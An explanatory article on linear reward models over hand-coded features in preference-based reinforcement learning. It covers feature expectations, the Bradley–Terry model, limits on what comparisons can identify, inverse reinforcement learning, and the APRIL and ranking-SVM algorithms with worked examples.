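# Linear reward models over hand-coded features in preference learning for control: why they worked on small tasks and where they failed

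## What does it mean for a reward to be linear in features?

A linear reward model scores behaviour as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number computed from a situation or a stretch of behaviour, such as the speed of a car or the distance between a robot's hand and a cup. Each feature has a weight, which sets how much the feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. Learning changes only the weights, not the features. Early systems usually used such a model when they learned control tasks, such as balancing a pole or riding a simulated bicycle, from human judgments of the form "this attempt was better than that one".

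### Learning from comparisons

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The state then changes, often partly by chance. For a car, the state might include its position, its speed and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions might be steering and braking. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory.

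The designer usually also supplies a reward function, which scores each state or step, and the agent tries to make the total large. Many designers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Two runs of the same policy can earn different totals because of chance. The expected return of a policy, also called its value, is the average total over its trajectories.

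Writing a reward function by hand can be hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and several other things. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could write down the right weights. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour.

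Comparisons require less of the person, who only has to watch two behaviours and pick the better one. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent performs a new trajectory and an expert ranks it against the best one so far. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and also let them answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. Some systems learn a policy directly from such answers. Others first estimate a numerical score for behaviour and then search for a policy that scores well. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reports that this score was most commonly a linear function of features.

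### Policies as points, goals as directions

Write φ(s) for the vector of features of state s, and w for the weight vector, a list with one number per feature. With k features, the linear reward model is

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, one feature might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 while the car is in the middle lane. The reward must be linear in these features, but it need not be linear in the raw measurements used to compute them. If a driver should hold 100 kilometres per hour, the reward cannot be linear in speed, because driving slower and driving faster are both worse. It can be linear in the squared difference between the speed and 100, so a designer can keep the model linear by including that squared difference as a feature.

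The model has a convenient consequence for whole policies. The value of a policy π is the average, over its trajectories, of the discounted rewards:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ].

Put w · φ(s) in place of each reward. The same w now appears in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

V(π) = E[ w · ( φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ) ].

The weights do not depend on chance, so w comes out of the average as well:

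V(π) = w · E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature over its trajectories. Even if the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, those parameters affect its value only through these k numbers.

We can therefore picture each policy as a point in k-dimensional space and the weight vector as an arrow. The farther a policy's point lies in the arrow's direction, the better the policy. Doubling the arrow's length doubles every policy's value but doesn't change their ranking, so the ranking depends only on the arrow's direction.

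*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of an agent moving through a maze of coloured cells. The three features are the amounts of red, green and blue in the current cell, and γ is 0.75. Behaviour that keeps mostly to the left side of the maze has feature totals of roughly (0.5, 3, 0.5), and behaviour that keeps to the bottom right corner has totals of roughly (2, 1, 1). If only green earns reward, w is (0, 1, 0) and the two behaviours score 3 and 1. If only red does, w is (1, 0, 0) and they score 0.5 and 2, so changing w reverses the ranking without changing the feature totals.

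This split between behaviour and goal is useful when the goal changes. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) had an agent learn the expected feature totals of each of its policies, so that it could compute each policy's value under a new goal with one dot product. They compared the agent to an animal that values food and water differently as its hunger and thirst change.

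The set of feature expectations that an agent can reach is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Suppose the agent tosses a coin once, at the start of a run, and follows policy π₁ with probability λ and policy π₂ otherwise. As Abbeel and Ng pointed out, its feature expectations are then λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), a point on the straight line between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). Because the set is convex and the reward is linear, at least one corner of the set gives the highest reward the agent can get, whatever the weights. For a three-by-three grid with two features, Brantley and colleagues drew the set for one starting cell and found five corners, each the best policy for a different reward. The bottom-left corner was the policy of always moving down, which is best when both weights are −1.

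Two policies at the same point in the picture have the same value under every weight vector. If a person prefers one to the other, no choice of weights can represent that preference.

### Three assumptions

The formula V(π) = w · μ(π), as people have used it, involves three assumptions that are often conflated. The first is additivity, which means that the value of a trajectory is the sum, possibly discounted, of the scores for its steps. The second is linearity, which means that each score is a weighted sum of features. The third is that the features are known, which means that someone has fixed the list of features before the weights are learned.

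A model can be linear in its features without being a sum over steps. Wirth and colleagues distinguish methods that score each step and add up the scores from methods that score a whole trajectory using features of that trajectory. For example, a linear model can give a weight to the highest speed reached during a run, even though that speed is not a sum over steps.

A reward model can also be additive over time steps without being linear in features. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to score each step of a clip and added up the scores, but they did not give the network a list of features to weigh.

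Known features are a separate matter again. In APRIL the robot sorts its own sensor and motor readings into clusters as it explores, and describes a trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each cluster. New clusters appear as the robot tries new policies, and earlier trajectories simply have a zero for them. The method for making features exists beforehand, but the features do not. (If all trajectories have the same length, these fractions are sums over steps and additivity holds. If the lengths differ it does not, because the fraction depends on the length of the whole run.)

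Clusters like these are generic features, meaning that a standard procedure produces them without using knowledge of the goal. Grid cells and Gaussian bumps spread over the state space are also generic features. Hand-coded features are ones that a person defines using knowledge of the task, such as "has just hit another car", and learned features are found by training, such as the last hidden layer of a neural network. Christiano and colleagues wrote that Akrour and colleagues could assume a reward "linear in the expectations of hand-coded features". That phrase combines all three assumptions, though "hand-coded" describes APRIL's clusters only loosely.

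### Why linearity needs a fixed list of features

Linearity alone does not restrict which reward functions are possible. If a task has n states, we can give each state its own indicator feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 in every other, and set the feature's weight to that state's reward. In a building of three rooms with rewards 5, −2 and 0, the weight vector is (5, −2, 0) and the feature vector of the middle room is (0, 1, 0). Their dot product is −2, the middle room's reward. Any reward function that depends only on the state is therefore linear in these features. *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives the construction with one feature for each state-action pair, which covers rewards that also depend on the action.

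Barreto and colleagues reached the same conclusion more directly, by making the reward itself one of the features and giving it a weight of 1. They could do this because they had assumed nothing about φ, so they called the linear form "not restrictive". *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) starts from the same formula but treats the linear form as a real limitation on the reward functions that the method can handle. The two views are compatible because Barreto and colleagues were describing a φ that can still be chosen to suit the reward, while the later paper was describing a φ that has to work for whatever reward comes along.

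The features therefore determine which rewards a linear model can express, as Abbeel and Ng's grid world shows. The grid had 128 by 128 cells. With one indicator per cell, the model could have expressed any reward, but it would have needed 16,384 weights, and the weight of any cell that appeared in no trajectory would have been a guess. Abbeel and Ng instead divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells and used one indicator per block. That left 64 weights, and a visit to one cell was informative about the 255 others in its block, but the model could not assign different rewards to cells in the same block. This restriction did no harm because they had generated the true reward block by block, but a person's actual wishes might not fit the chosen features.

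### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn weights from comparisons one needs a link between scores and answers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be the logistic function of the difference in their total rewards. With a linear reward the total for A is w · μ(A), where μ(A) holds the feature totals of that one trajectory or clip, and so

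P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (μ(A) − μ(B)))).

If two trajectories have equal total reward, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues likened this scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Methods that learn from comparisons usually don't discount later rewards. In Wirth and colleagues' survey, all the methods that learn a reward for each step set γ to 1 when scoring a trajectory, so that the person comparing trajectories need not account for discounting.

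Suppose a driving task has two features, the share of the route covered and the number of lane departures. Drive A covers 0.8 of the route with three departures, so its totals are (0.8, 3). Drive B covers 0.6 with none, so its totals are (0.6, 0). If w is (1, −0.1), one lane departure cancels out a tenth of the route, so A scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and B scores 0.6. With a lead of only 0.1, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person picks B is about 0.525. Multiplying w by 10 gives (10, −1), which leaves the best policy unchanged but increases B's lead to 1 and the probability to about 0.73.

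Now suppose that the person makes no mistakes and picks B. Then w · (μ(B) − μ(A)) is positive, that is, −0.2w₁ − 3w₂ > 0. If the weight on progress is 1, the weight on lane departures must be below −1/15, or about −0.067. The true value of −0.1 satisfies this inequality, and so does −5. The weight vectors that agree with every comparison so far make up the version space, and each new answer can shrink it.

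### What comparisons cannot settle

More answers from a person who makes no mistakes can narrow the direction of w but not its length, because w and 2w order every pair in the same way. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this for reward functions in general. They also showed that Bradley–Terry noise helps, because how often a person picks B then indicates the size of its lead, which error-free answers cannot do. If the person picks B 52 times in 100, the lead is small, and if 95 times, it is large.

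The argument assumes we know how noisy the person's answers are. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, multiplies the total rewards by a rationality constant β. The teacher answers at random when β = 0, and its mistakes vanish as β goes to infinity. The answer probabilities depend only on the product of β and w, so the length of w is again undetermined when β is unknown. One remedy is to fix the scale of w by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, and assigns the remaining scale to the noise.

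Even error-free answers can leave both the overall scale of the rewards and the proportions between them undetermined. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but the proportions do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. Someone comparing the three outcomes in pairs will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers will be identical even though the right actions differ.

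Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot determine an additive constant in the reward. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the total for each n-step clip by cn, so the difference between the two totals does not change. Likewise, a feature that equals 1 at every step has the same total in both clips, so its weight never affects the comparison.

The constant is harmless when every run has the same length, but it may change how an agent behaves if the agent can end a run early. Knox and colleagues considered a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Yet the two reward functions predict the same answers to every comparison. Knox and colleagues suspected that this is partly why researchers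 so often give all runs a fixed length. The problem does not arise in the setting that Skalse and colleagues analysed, because they allowed comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including an empty one.

The weights on other combinations of features can be left undetermined in the same way. If, in every pair a person sees, the drive with more lane departures also has more hard braking, always in the same ratio, the answers don't show which of the two the person minds. More generally, *The Missing Coefficients* states that the answers determine the weights, apart from scale, if the feature differences between clips span the whole feature space, meaning that they vary in every direction.

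Knox and colleagues also objected to the assumption that people judge clips by summing their rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula counts only the reward inside the clip. If one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first, because only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip. Most viewers would presumably choose the second. Knox and colleagues proposed replacing summed reward with regret, which measures how far each action in the clip falls short of the best one available. When they collected comparisons from people in a grid world about deliveries, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. Their objection applies to any reward function, whether a weighted sum of two features or a deep neural network.

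## Why did early researchers assume it?

The linear reward came into preference learning from inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. A reward is more useful than a copy of the policy because it carries over to new situations. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the expert's preferences stay the same (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers also had some reason to expect rewards to be simple. Abbeel and Ng cited work in biomechanics in which simple hand-built reward functions, such as one favouring smooth movement, explained complicated limb movements in primates.

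### A linear programme for rewards

Ng and Russell began with a finite number of states and an expert whose whole policy the learner knows. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, work through the derivation. Give each state an unknown reward and collect these rewards in a vector r. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's actions. The values v of the states then satisfy v = r + γP*v, so v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r. The expert's action is the best one in a state if it leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. For every alternative action a, with its own table P_a, this gives

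(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The learner knows everything in front of r, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

Consider an agent that can stay or switch between two states, A and B, with rewards r_A and r_B and γ = 0.5. The expert switches from A to B and then stays there, so the value of B is 2r_B and the value of A is r_A + r_B. The expert's actions are optimal whenever r_B ≥ r_A. Many rewards satisfy this, including zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that maximized the difference in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. They also limited the size of each reward. In the example, the differences add up to 2(r_B − r_A). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the solution is r_B = 1 and r_A = −1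 for any λ below 2, and zero everywhere for any λ above 2.

This is a linear programme, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Linear programmes are convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. The programme stays convex however many features the reward uses. Zhu and colleagues solved it for a 16-by-16 grid, with a separate unknown reward for each of the 256 cells, in 1.65 seconds. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94 percent of the cells.

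A table cannot list a reward for every state when the states are continuous, such as a car's position and speed. For these problems, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, or features. The value of the expert's policy is then a sum with the same weights, w₁V₁ + … + w_kV_k, where V_i is the value the policy would have if feature i were the whole reward. The inequalities therefore remain linear, but the unknowns are now the k weights. For the mountain car, an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the features were 26 evenly spaced Gaussian functions.

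Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two other changes for continuous states. The learner checks the inequalities only at a sample of states, and it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, because there may be no weights that make the expert's policy optimal. Ng and Russell also had a version for cases where the expert's behavior is known only from recorded trajectories, which the slides describe as not very practical but an important first step.

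### Matching features instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Instead of looking for the true reward, they looked for a policy π whose feature expectations lie close to the expert's, μ_E. Suppose the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, and the true weight vector w has length at most 1. Then the two policies' returns differ by

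|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It holds because a dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1. The argument does not depend on which w is the true one, so the learner can perform almost as well as the expert without finding out what the expert wants. If w can have length up to W, the bound becomes Wε.

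For example, let μ_E be (2, 1) and μ(π) be (1.9, 1.1), which are about 0.14 apart. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the returns are 2.00 and 2.02. With weights (0.71, −0.71), which point in the direction of μ_E − μ(π), the returns differ by the full 0.14. *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) proves that the largest difference in returns over all weight vectors of length at most 1 always equals the distance between μ_E and μ(π), so no tighter bound holds for all such weights.

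The guarantee from matching features holds only if the reward is linear, or nearly linear, in those features. Suppose average speed is the only feature, and the driver wants to hold 100 kilometres per hour. A car that spends half its time at 80 and half at 120 has the same average speed as one that holds 100 throughout, yet the driver would rate the two very differently. Abbeel and Ng showed that a small error in the linear form reduces the learner's performance by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

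Their algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weight vector under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The agent then chooses at random among the policies found, with probabilities that bring its feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

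The number of expert trajectories needed depends on the number of features. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. The number of states does not appear. In the grid of 128 by 128 cells, with δ = 0.05, replacing one feature per cell by one per block reduces this figure by a factor of more than 400. In the experiment, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance, and it needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng gave it only the features of the blocks that carried a reward. Policies that had to follow the same rule everywhere within a block never reached the expert's level. The reward was the same throughout a block but the best action was not, so in this task the reward really was simpler than the policy.

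### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on a simulated highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The reward had 15 features. Five showed which lane or roadside the car was in, and ten showed the distance to the nearest car in its lane, in car lengths, with zero meaning a collision. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and picked a policy from the results by inspection.

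| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, expert | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
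| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two experts collided equally often, but one wanted to and the other did not care. The weight on collision is 0.108 for the first and close to zero for the second, whose largest weight, 0.813, is on the middle lane. These weights made intuitive sense, but Abbeel and Ng warned that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The experiment had no true reward for comparison, so they could judge success only by comparing the behaviour. Arora and Doshi describe a later application to real helicopters, in which the learner inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features.

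### From demonstrations to comparisons

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were interested in swarms of small robots. A person can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, but can say which of two runs is better. The researchers therefore replaced demonstrations with rankings and kept the weighted sum. Because a person's time is limited, they wanted a good policy after "a few dozen to a couple hundred" rankings.

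Fitting the weights w remained a convex problem because each answer gives a linear inequality in w. This holds for any number of features, as long as the reward is linear in the weights. Having few features only makes the problem smaller, as *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes of the fixed basis functions in Ng and Russell's method. Fitting a neural network is generally not a convex problem, because the network's output is not linear in its parameters.

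The small budget of comparisons is a reason to want few unknowns. A comparison with two possible answers yields at most one bit, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. With 15 weights, there are 14 proportions to learn, because the overall scale does not matter. Placing each proportion at one of 100 levels takes about 93 bits, and so at least that many comparisons, which is within the budget. With 1,000 weights, the same precision takes more than 6,600. This argument applies to any model with adjustable parameters, linear or not. A nonlinear reward function with 15 parameters would fit within the budget, but a linear one with a weight for each of 16,384 grid cells would not.

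The 2011 system, however, had many unknowns. Like APRIL after it, it made its features by clustering sensor and motor readings, and there could be almost 1,000 clusters. In a maze, the robot reached its target after an average of 39 demonstrations. Even a complete ranking of 39 demonstrations, without ties, carries only about 154 bits, far too few to determine hundreds of weights. But the system only needed weights that led to a better policy. Among the weight vectors that fitted the rankings well, it chose a short one, which gave zero weight to any cluster the robot had not yet visited. A preference for small weights can thus partly make up for a long list of features.

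A short list of features can also fail if it doesn't describe the behaviour that people judge. Akrour and colleagues tried a linear score over the 121 parameters of the robot's neural-network controller instead of over its clusters. The robot learned very little in the maze, and the score gave no advantage over using the expert's rankings directly. In the APRIL paper, they explained that a small change in a controller's parameters can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, and so change everything that follows.

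Linearity also makes it easy to rescore policies when the reward weights w change. Once a robot has estimated its policies' feature expectations, it needs only one dot product per policy to score them under a new w. Scoring 50 policies under 1,000 candidate weight vectors takes 50,000 dot products and no new runs, which is valuable for a real robot without a simulator. With a nonlinear reward, the robot could still store its trajectories and rescore every step, but the k feature expectations per policy would no longer be enough. In both cases, finding the best new policy for a new w still requires a search.

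A person can also inspect the weights. In the driving experiment, for example, a negative weight on collisions is easy to check. This requires features that have clear meanings and are few enough to read. In the 2011 system, a high weight marks a cluster of readings that good runs tend to visit, but a person would struggle to say what one pattern of eight infrared readings and two motor commands stands for, let alone check hundreds of them.

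### The case for linearity in 2026

Researchers still make much the same case. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose a linear reward and fit its weights to a person's preferences. They credit Ng and Russell with arguing that linear rewards are "necessary" to keep the computation feasible and usually suffice to express what the designer wants. Their restatement also pairs linearity with covering a representative sample of states and turning constraints into penalties. Any nonlinearity goes into the basis functions.

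Inverse reinforcement learning does not require a linear reward. Linearity makes Ng and Russell's method a linear programme, but Arora and Doshi describe later methods that train neural networks as reward functions. Those methods can still compute a fit, though it is not guaranteed to be the best one. Whether linear rewards are sufficient depends on the features, since a list of 15 may leave out something that matters.

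A learner could also sample states and penalize constraint violations when the reward is a neural network, so neither technique is an advantage of linearity. In Ng and Russell's method, the penalties partly make up for a weakness of the linear form, since there may be no weighted sum of the fixed features that explains the expert's behavior.

Shi and Knox add three reasons for using linear rewards. First, linear rewards are interpretable, although this also requires a short list of meaningful features. Second, linearity makes it possible to use successor features, which are a policy's expected feature totals. Third, linearity means that each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane, which their fitting method requires. But the number of questions the person must answer also depends on the number of features, n, and grows at most in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is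 the size of the initial region of weights and ε is the error allowed. Shi and Knox expect n to be small in practice. With 1,000 features, the bound would be more than 100 times as large as with 10.

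## How are the weights learned from comparisons?

When a person prefers one behaviour to another, the answer limits where the weight vector w can point. Akrour and colleagues built three algorithms on this fact between 2011 and 2014. In each, the robot shows a behaviour, a person compares it with an earlier one, the algorithm updates its estimate of w, and the robot searches for a better behaviour. Many weight vectors usually fit the answers, so the algorithm has to choose one or average over them. It also has to choose the next behaviour well, because the person will answer only a few dozen questions.

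### Three answers in two dimensions

Suppose a drive has two features, the distance covered in kilometres and the number of lane departures, with weights w = (w₁, w₂). Each comparison gives a difference vector, which is the preferred drive's feature totals minus the rejected drive's. If the person makes no mistakes, w has a positive dot product with this vector, so it points within 90 degrees of it. Before the first answer, w can point anywhere in the full 360 degrees.

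| Preferred drive, relative to the other | Difference | Condition on w | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km farther, same number of departures | (1, 0) | w₁ > 0 | 180° |
| 1 km farther, one departure fewer | (1, −1) | w₁ > w₂ | 135° |
| 1 km less far, two departures fewer | (−1, −2) | w₂ < −w₁/2 | about 63° |

Each answer excludes half of all directions, but earlier answers may have already excluded some of them. The second answer removes only 45 new degrees because the first had already excluded the other 135. The third answer makes the second redundant, since any w with w₁ > 0 and w₂ < −w₁/2 also has w₁ > w₂. In all the remaining directions, reward increases with distance, and one lane departure lowers it by more than half a kilometre raises it.

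With more features, each answer rules out all weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin, leaving a version space that is a cone with flat sides. Only the direction of w affects which item scores higher, so *Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) fixes the length of w at 1, which turns the cone into a patch on a sphere. In the driving example, the patch is an arc of 63 degrees. The cone is convex, so the average of any weight vectors that fit all the answers also fits them.

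### Demonstrate, rank, fit, search

The 2011 algorithm, preference-based policy learning, begins with two policies from a random set. One spreads its time as evenly as possible over the clusters of sensor and motor readings, and the other visits clusters as different as possible from those of the first. Most random policies do nothing of interest, and Akrour and colleagues wanted two runs that the expert could tell apart. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

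1. The robot runs a policy in front of the expert.
2. The expert ranks the run against the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm fits w to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them, and selects one to show next.

A ranking of t runs contains t(t − 1)/2 ordered pairs, so ten runs supply 45 inequalities for the third step. (APRIL asks for only one comparison per run, so each run supplies one inequality.)

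The fourth step uses an evolution strategy. It adds random noise to the parameters of the current best policy, runs seven variants, keeps the best and repeats. In the maze experiment, the robot did ten of these rounds between questions, so it made 70 runs for each one it showed the expert.

The score in this search is not just w · μ. Because unvisited clusters have a weight of zero, w gives the robot no reason to look for new ones. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for runs unlike the earlier ones. If a is the number of clusters that only the new run visits, b the number that only the old run visits, and c the number that both visit, the difference between the runs is

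(a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c)).

Two runs that visit exactly the same clusters have a difference of −1. If each run visits ten clusters and they share five, the difference is 0.5. The bonus is the difference from the most similar earlier run, multiplied by a factor α that rises after a successful demonstration and falls after an unsuccessful one.

### Margin and slack

To fit w, the 2011 algorithm uses a ranking support vector machine, which solves the following problem:

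minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_ij

subject to w · μ_i − w · μ_j ≥ 1 − ξ_ij and ξ_ij ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j.

Without the ξ terms, the preferred run must lead by at least 1 in every pair. Any positive number would work in place of 1, but without a minimum lead, w could shrink towards zero and still order every pair correctly. Dividing w by its length gives a vector of length 1, under which each lead is at least 1/‖w‖, the margin. The shortest w that meets the constraints therefore points in the direction that makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

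The slack ξ_ij is the amount by which a lead falls short of 1. If it is between 0 and 1, the model still orders the pair correctly, but with a lead of less than 1. If it exceeds 1, the model orders the pair the opposite way from the expert. The constant C sets the penalty on slack, so a small C allows the algorithm to fit some answers badly to get a shorter w.

In the driving example, the solution without slack is w = (1, −1). The leads in the three comparisons are 1, 2 and 1, and the objective is ½ · 2 = 1. With C = 1, the value in the 2011 experiments, w = (0.6, −0.8) has a lower objective. Its lead in the first comparison is 0.6, so the slack is 0.4 and the objective is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With C = 100, the value in APRIL, that slack would add 40 to the objective, and the solution is (1, −1) again. Both vectors fit all three answers, but one more lane departure cancels out 1 extra kilometre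 under (1, −1) and 1.33 under (0.6, −0.8). A drive that goes 1.2 kilometres farther with one more departure therefore ranks higher under the first vector and lower under the second.

Akrour and colleagues also solved the problem by hand for RiverSwim, an artificial task in which the agent should get as far right as it can along a chain of states. Each state has a feature that is 1 if the agent reaches it. Suppose three runs get as far as states 2, 5 and 10, and the expert ranks them in that order from worst to best. The weights of states 3 to 5 must then add up to 1, and so must those of states 6 to 10. In the shortest w, each state in the first group has a weight of 1/3, each state in the second has 1/5, and all others have zero.

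A run that reaches state 11 therefore scores the same as one that reaches state 10. State 11 has its own weight, which no comparison has yet affected, although a person would guess from the rankings that farther right is better. The bonus for new behaviour breaks the tie. If the chain has N states, a random mutation of the best policy has a probability of at least 1/(eN), about 1.8 percent for N = 20, of producing the policy that goes exactly one state farther. Akrour and colleagues proved that the algorithm selects this policy once it appears, provided that α is small enough. The proof depends on the bonus as much as on w, and it covers a task whose features match the goal exactly.

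A cluster's weight can change as the robot improves, so a high weight is not a lasting estimate of how good the cluster is. A cluster halfway to the goal can have a high weight while most runs fail to get that far, then lose it once the robot regularly gets farther.

### Why the score applies to behaviour

These algorithms describe each policy by the parameters of its neural network and by its feature totals. The robot searches over the parameters but scores the feature totals, because a linear score over the parameters had failed in the maze.

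If a policy's score is linear in its parameters, adding 0.1 to one connection always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other connections are. But in a neural network, a tiny change can redirect a whole run, while a much larger one may have no effect. Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. The 2011 networks had ten hidden neurons, which can be rearranged together with their connections in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the robot does, yet a linear score would generally give these arrangements different values. A linear score over unrestricted parameters also has no maximum, because moving farther in the direction of w always raises it.

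Scoring behaviour avoids these problems. Two networks that spend their time in the same clusters get the same score, and the same w can score a controller of a different design. The number of weights to learn also doesn't depend on the size of the network, which had 37 parameters in one APRIL experiment and 397 in another.

The robot usually has to run a policy to measure that policy's feature totals, and there is no practical way to work backwards from desirable totals to the network that would produce them. The 2011 and 2012 algorithms therefore searched by trial and error.

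### APRIL: choosing the next behaviour

The bonus in the 2011 algorithm rewards any new behaviour, including behaviour that the earlier answers already suggest is bad. APRIL replaces it with a criterion that uses the whole version space. Write u* for the feature vector of the best trajectory so far and u for that of a new one. After the comparison, the expert keeps whichever is better. The expected utility of selection is the average score of the trajectory that the expert keeps:

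EUS(u) = E_w[ max(w · u, w · u*) ],

where the average runs over all w in the version space.

In the driving example after three answers, suppose the remaining 63 degrees of directions are equally likely and w has length 1. Drive A goes 100 metres farther than the best drive so far, with the same number of lane departures. It scores higher than that drive under every remaining w, by 0.05 on average. Drive B goes 1.6 kilometres farther than the best drive so far but has one more departure. Its average score is about 0.01 below the current best, so an algorithm that maximised only the average score would choose A.

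But B loses only if a departure outweighs 1.6 kilometres, and in that case the person keeps the old drive, so the gain is zero. Counted this way, B's average gain is 0.25, five times that of A. The comparison with B also reduces the version space from 63 degrees to 31 or 32, depending on the answer, while the comparison with A leaves it unchanged.

Viappiani and Boutilier had devised the criterion in 2010 for recommendation systems. They showed that, if the person makes no mistakes, the best set of items to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Akrour explained why in a 2024 lecture, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*. A good set of recommendations contains varied items, and a choice between varied items is informative. Because the aim is a good policy rather than a precise w, a question scores no higher under this criterion for pinning down weights that don't affect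 which behaviour is best.

With many features, computing the exact average over the version space takes too much computation. A new trajectory u splits the version space into a part W⁺, where u beats u*, and a part W⁻, where it doesn't. Because the score is linear in w, the average score of u over W⁺ equals its score under a single vector, the centre of mass of W⁺. Akrour and colleagues therefore needed only the centre of mass and probability of each part, and they approximated both.

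For each centre of mass they substituted the centre of the largest ball that fits inside that part. A support vector machine finds it, so the algorithm solves the problem of the previous section twice, once with "u beats u*" added to the answers and once with the opposite. Call the solutions w⁺ and w⁻. For the probability of each part they substituted 1/F, where F is the minimum value of the objective ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ. When a part is narrow, the margin is small, w has to be long, and F is large. The approximate criterion for a policy is the average, over its trajectories, of

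(1/F(w⁺)) w⁺ · u + (1/F(w⁻)) w⁻ · u*.

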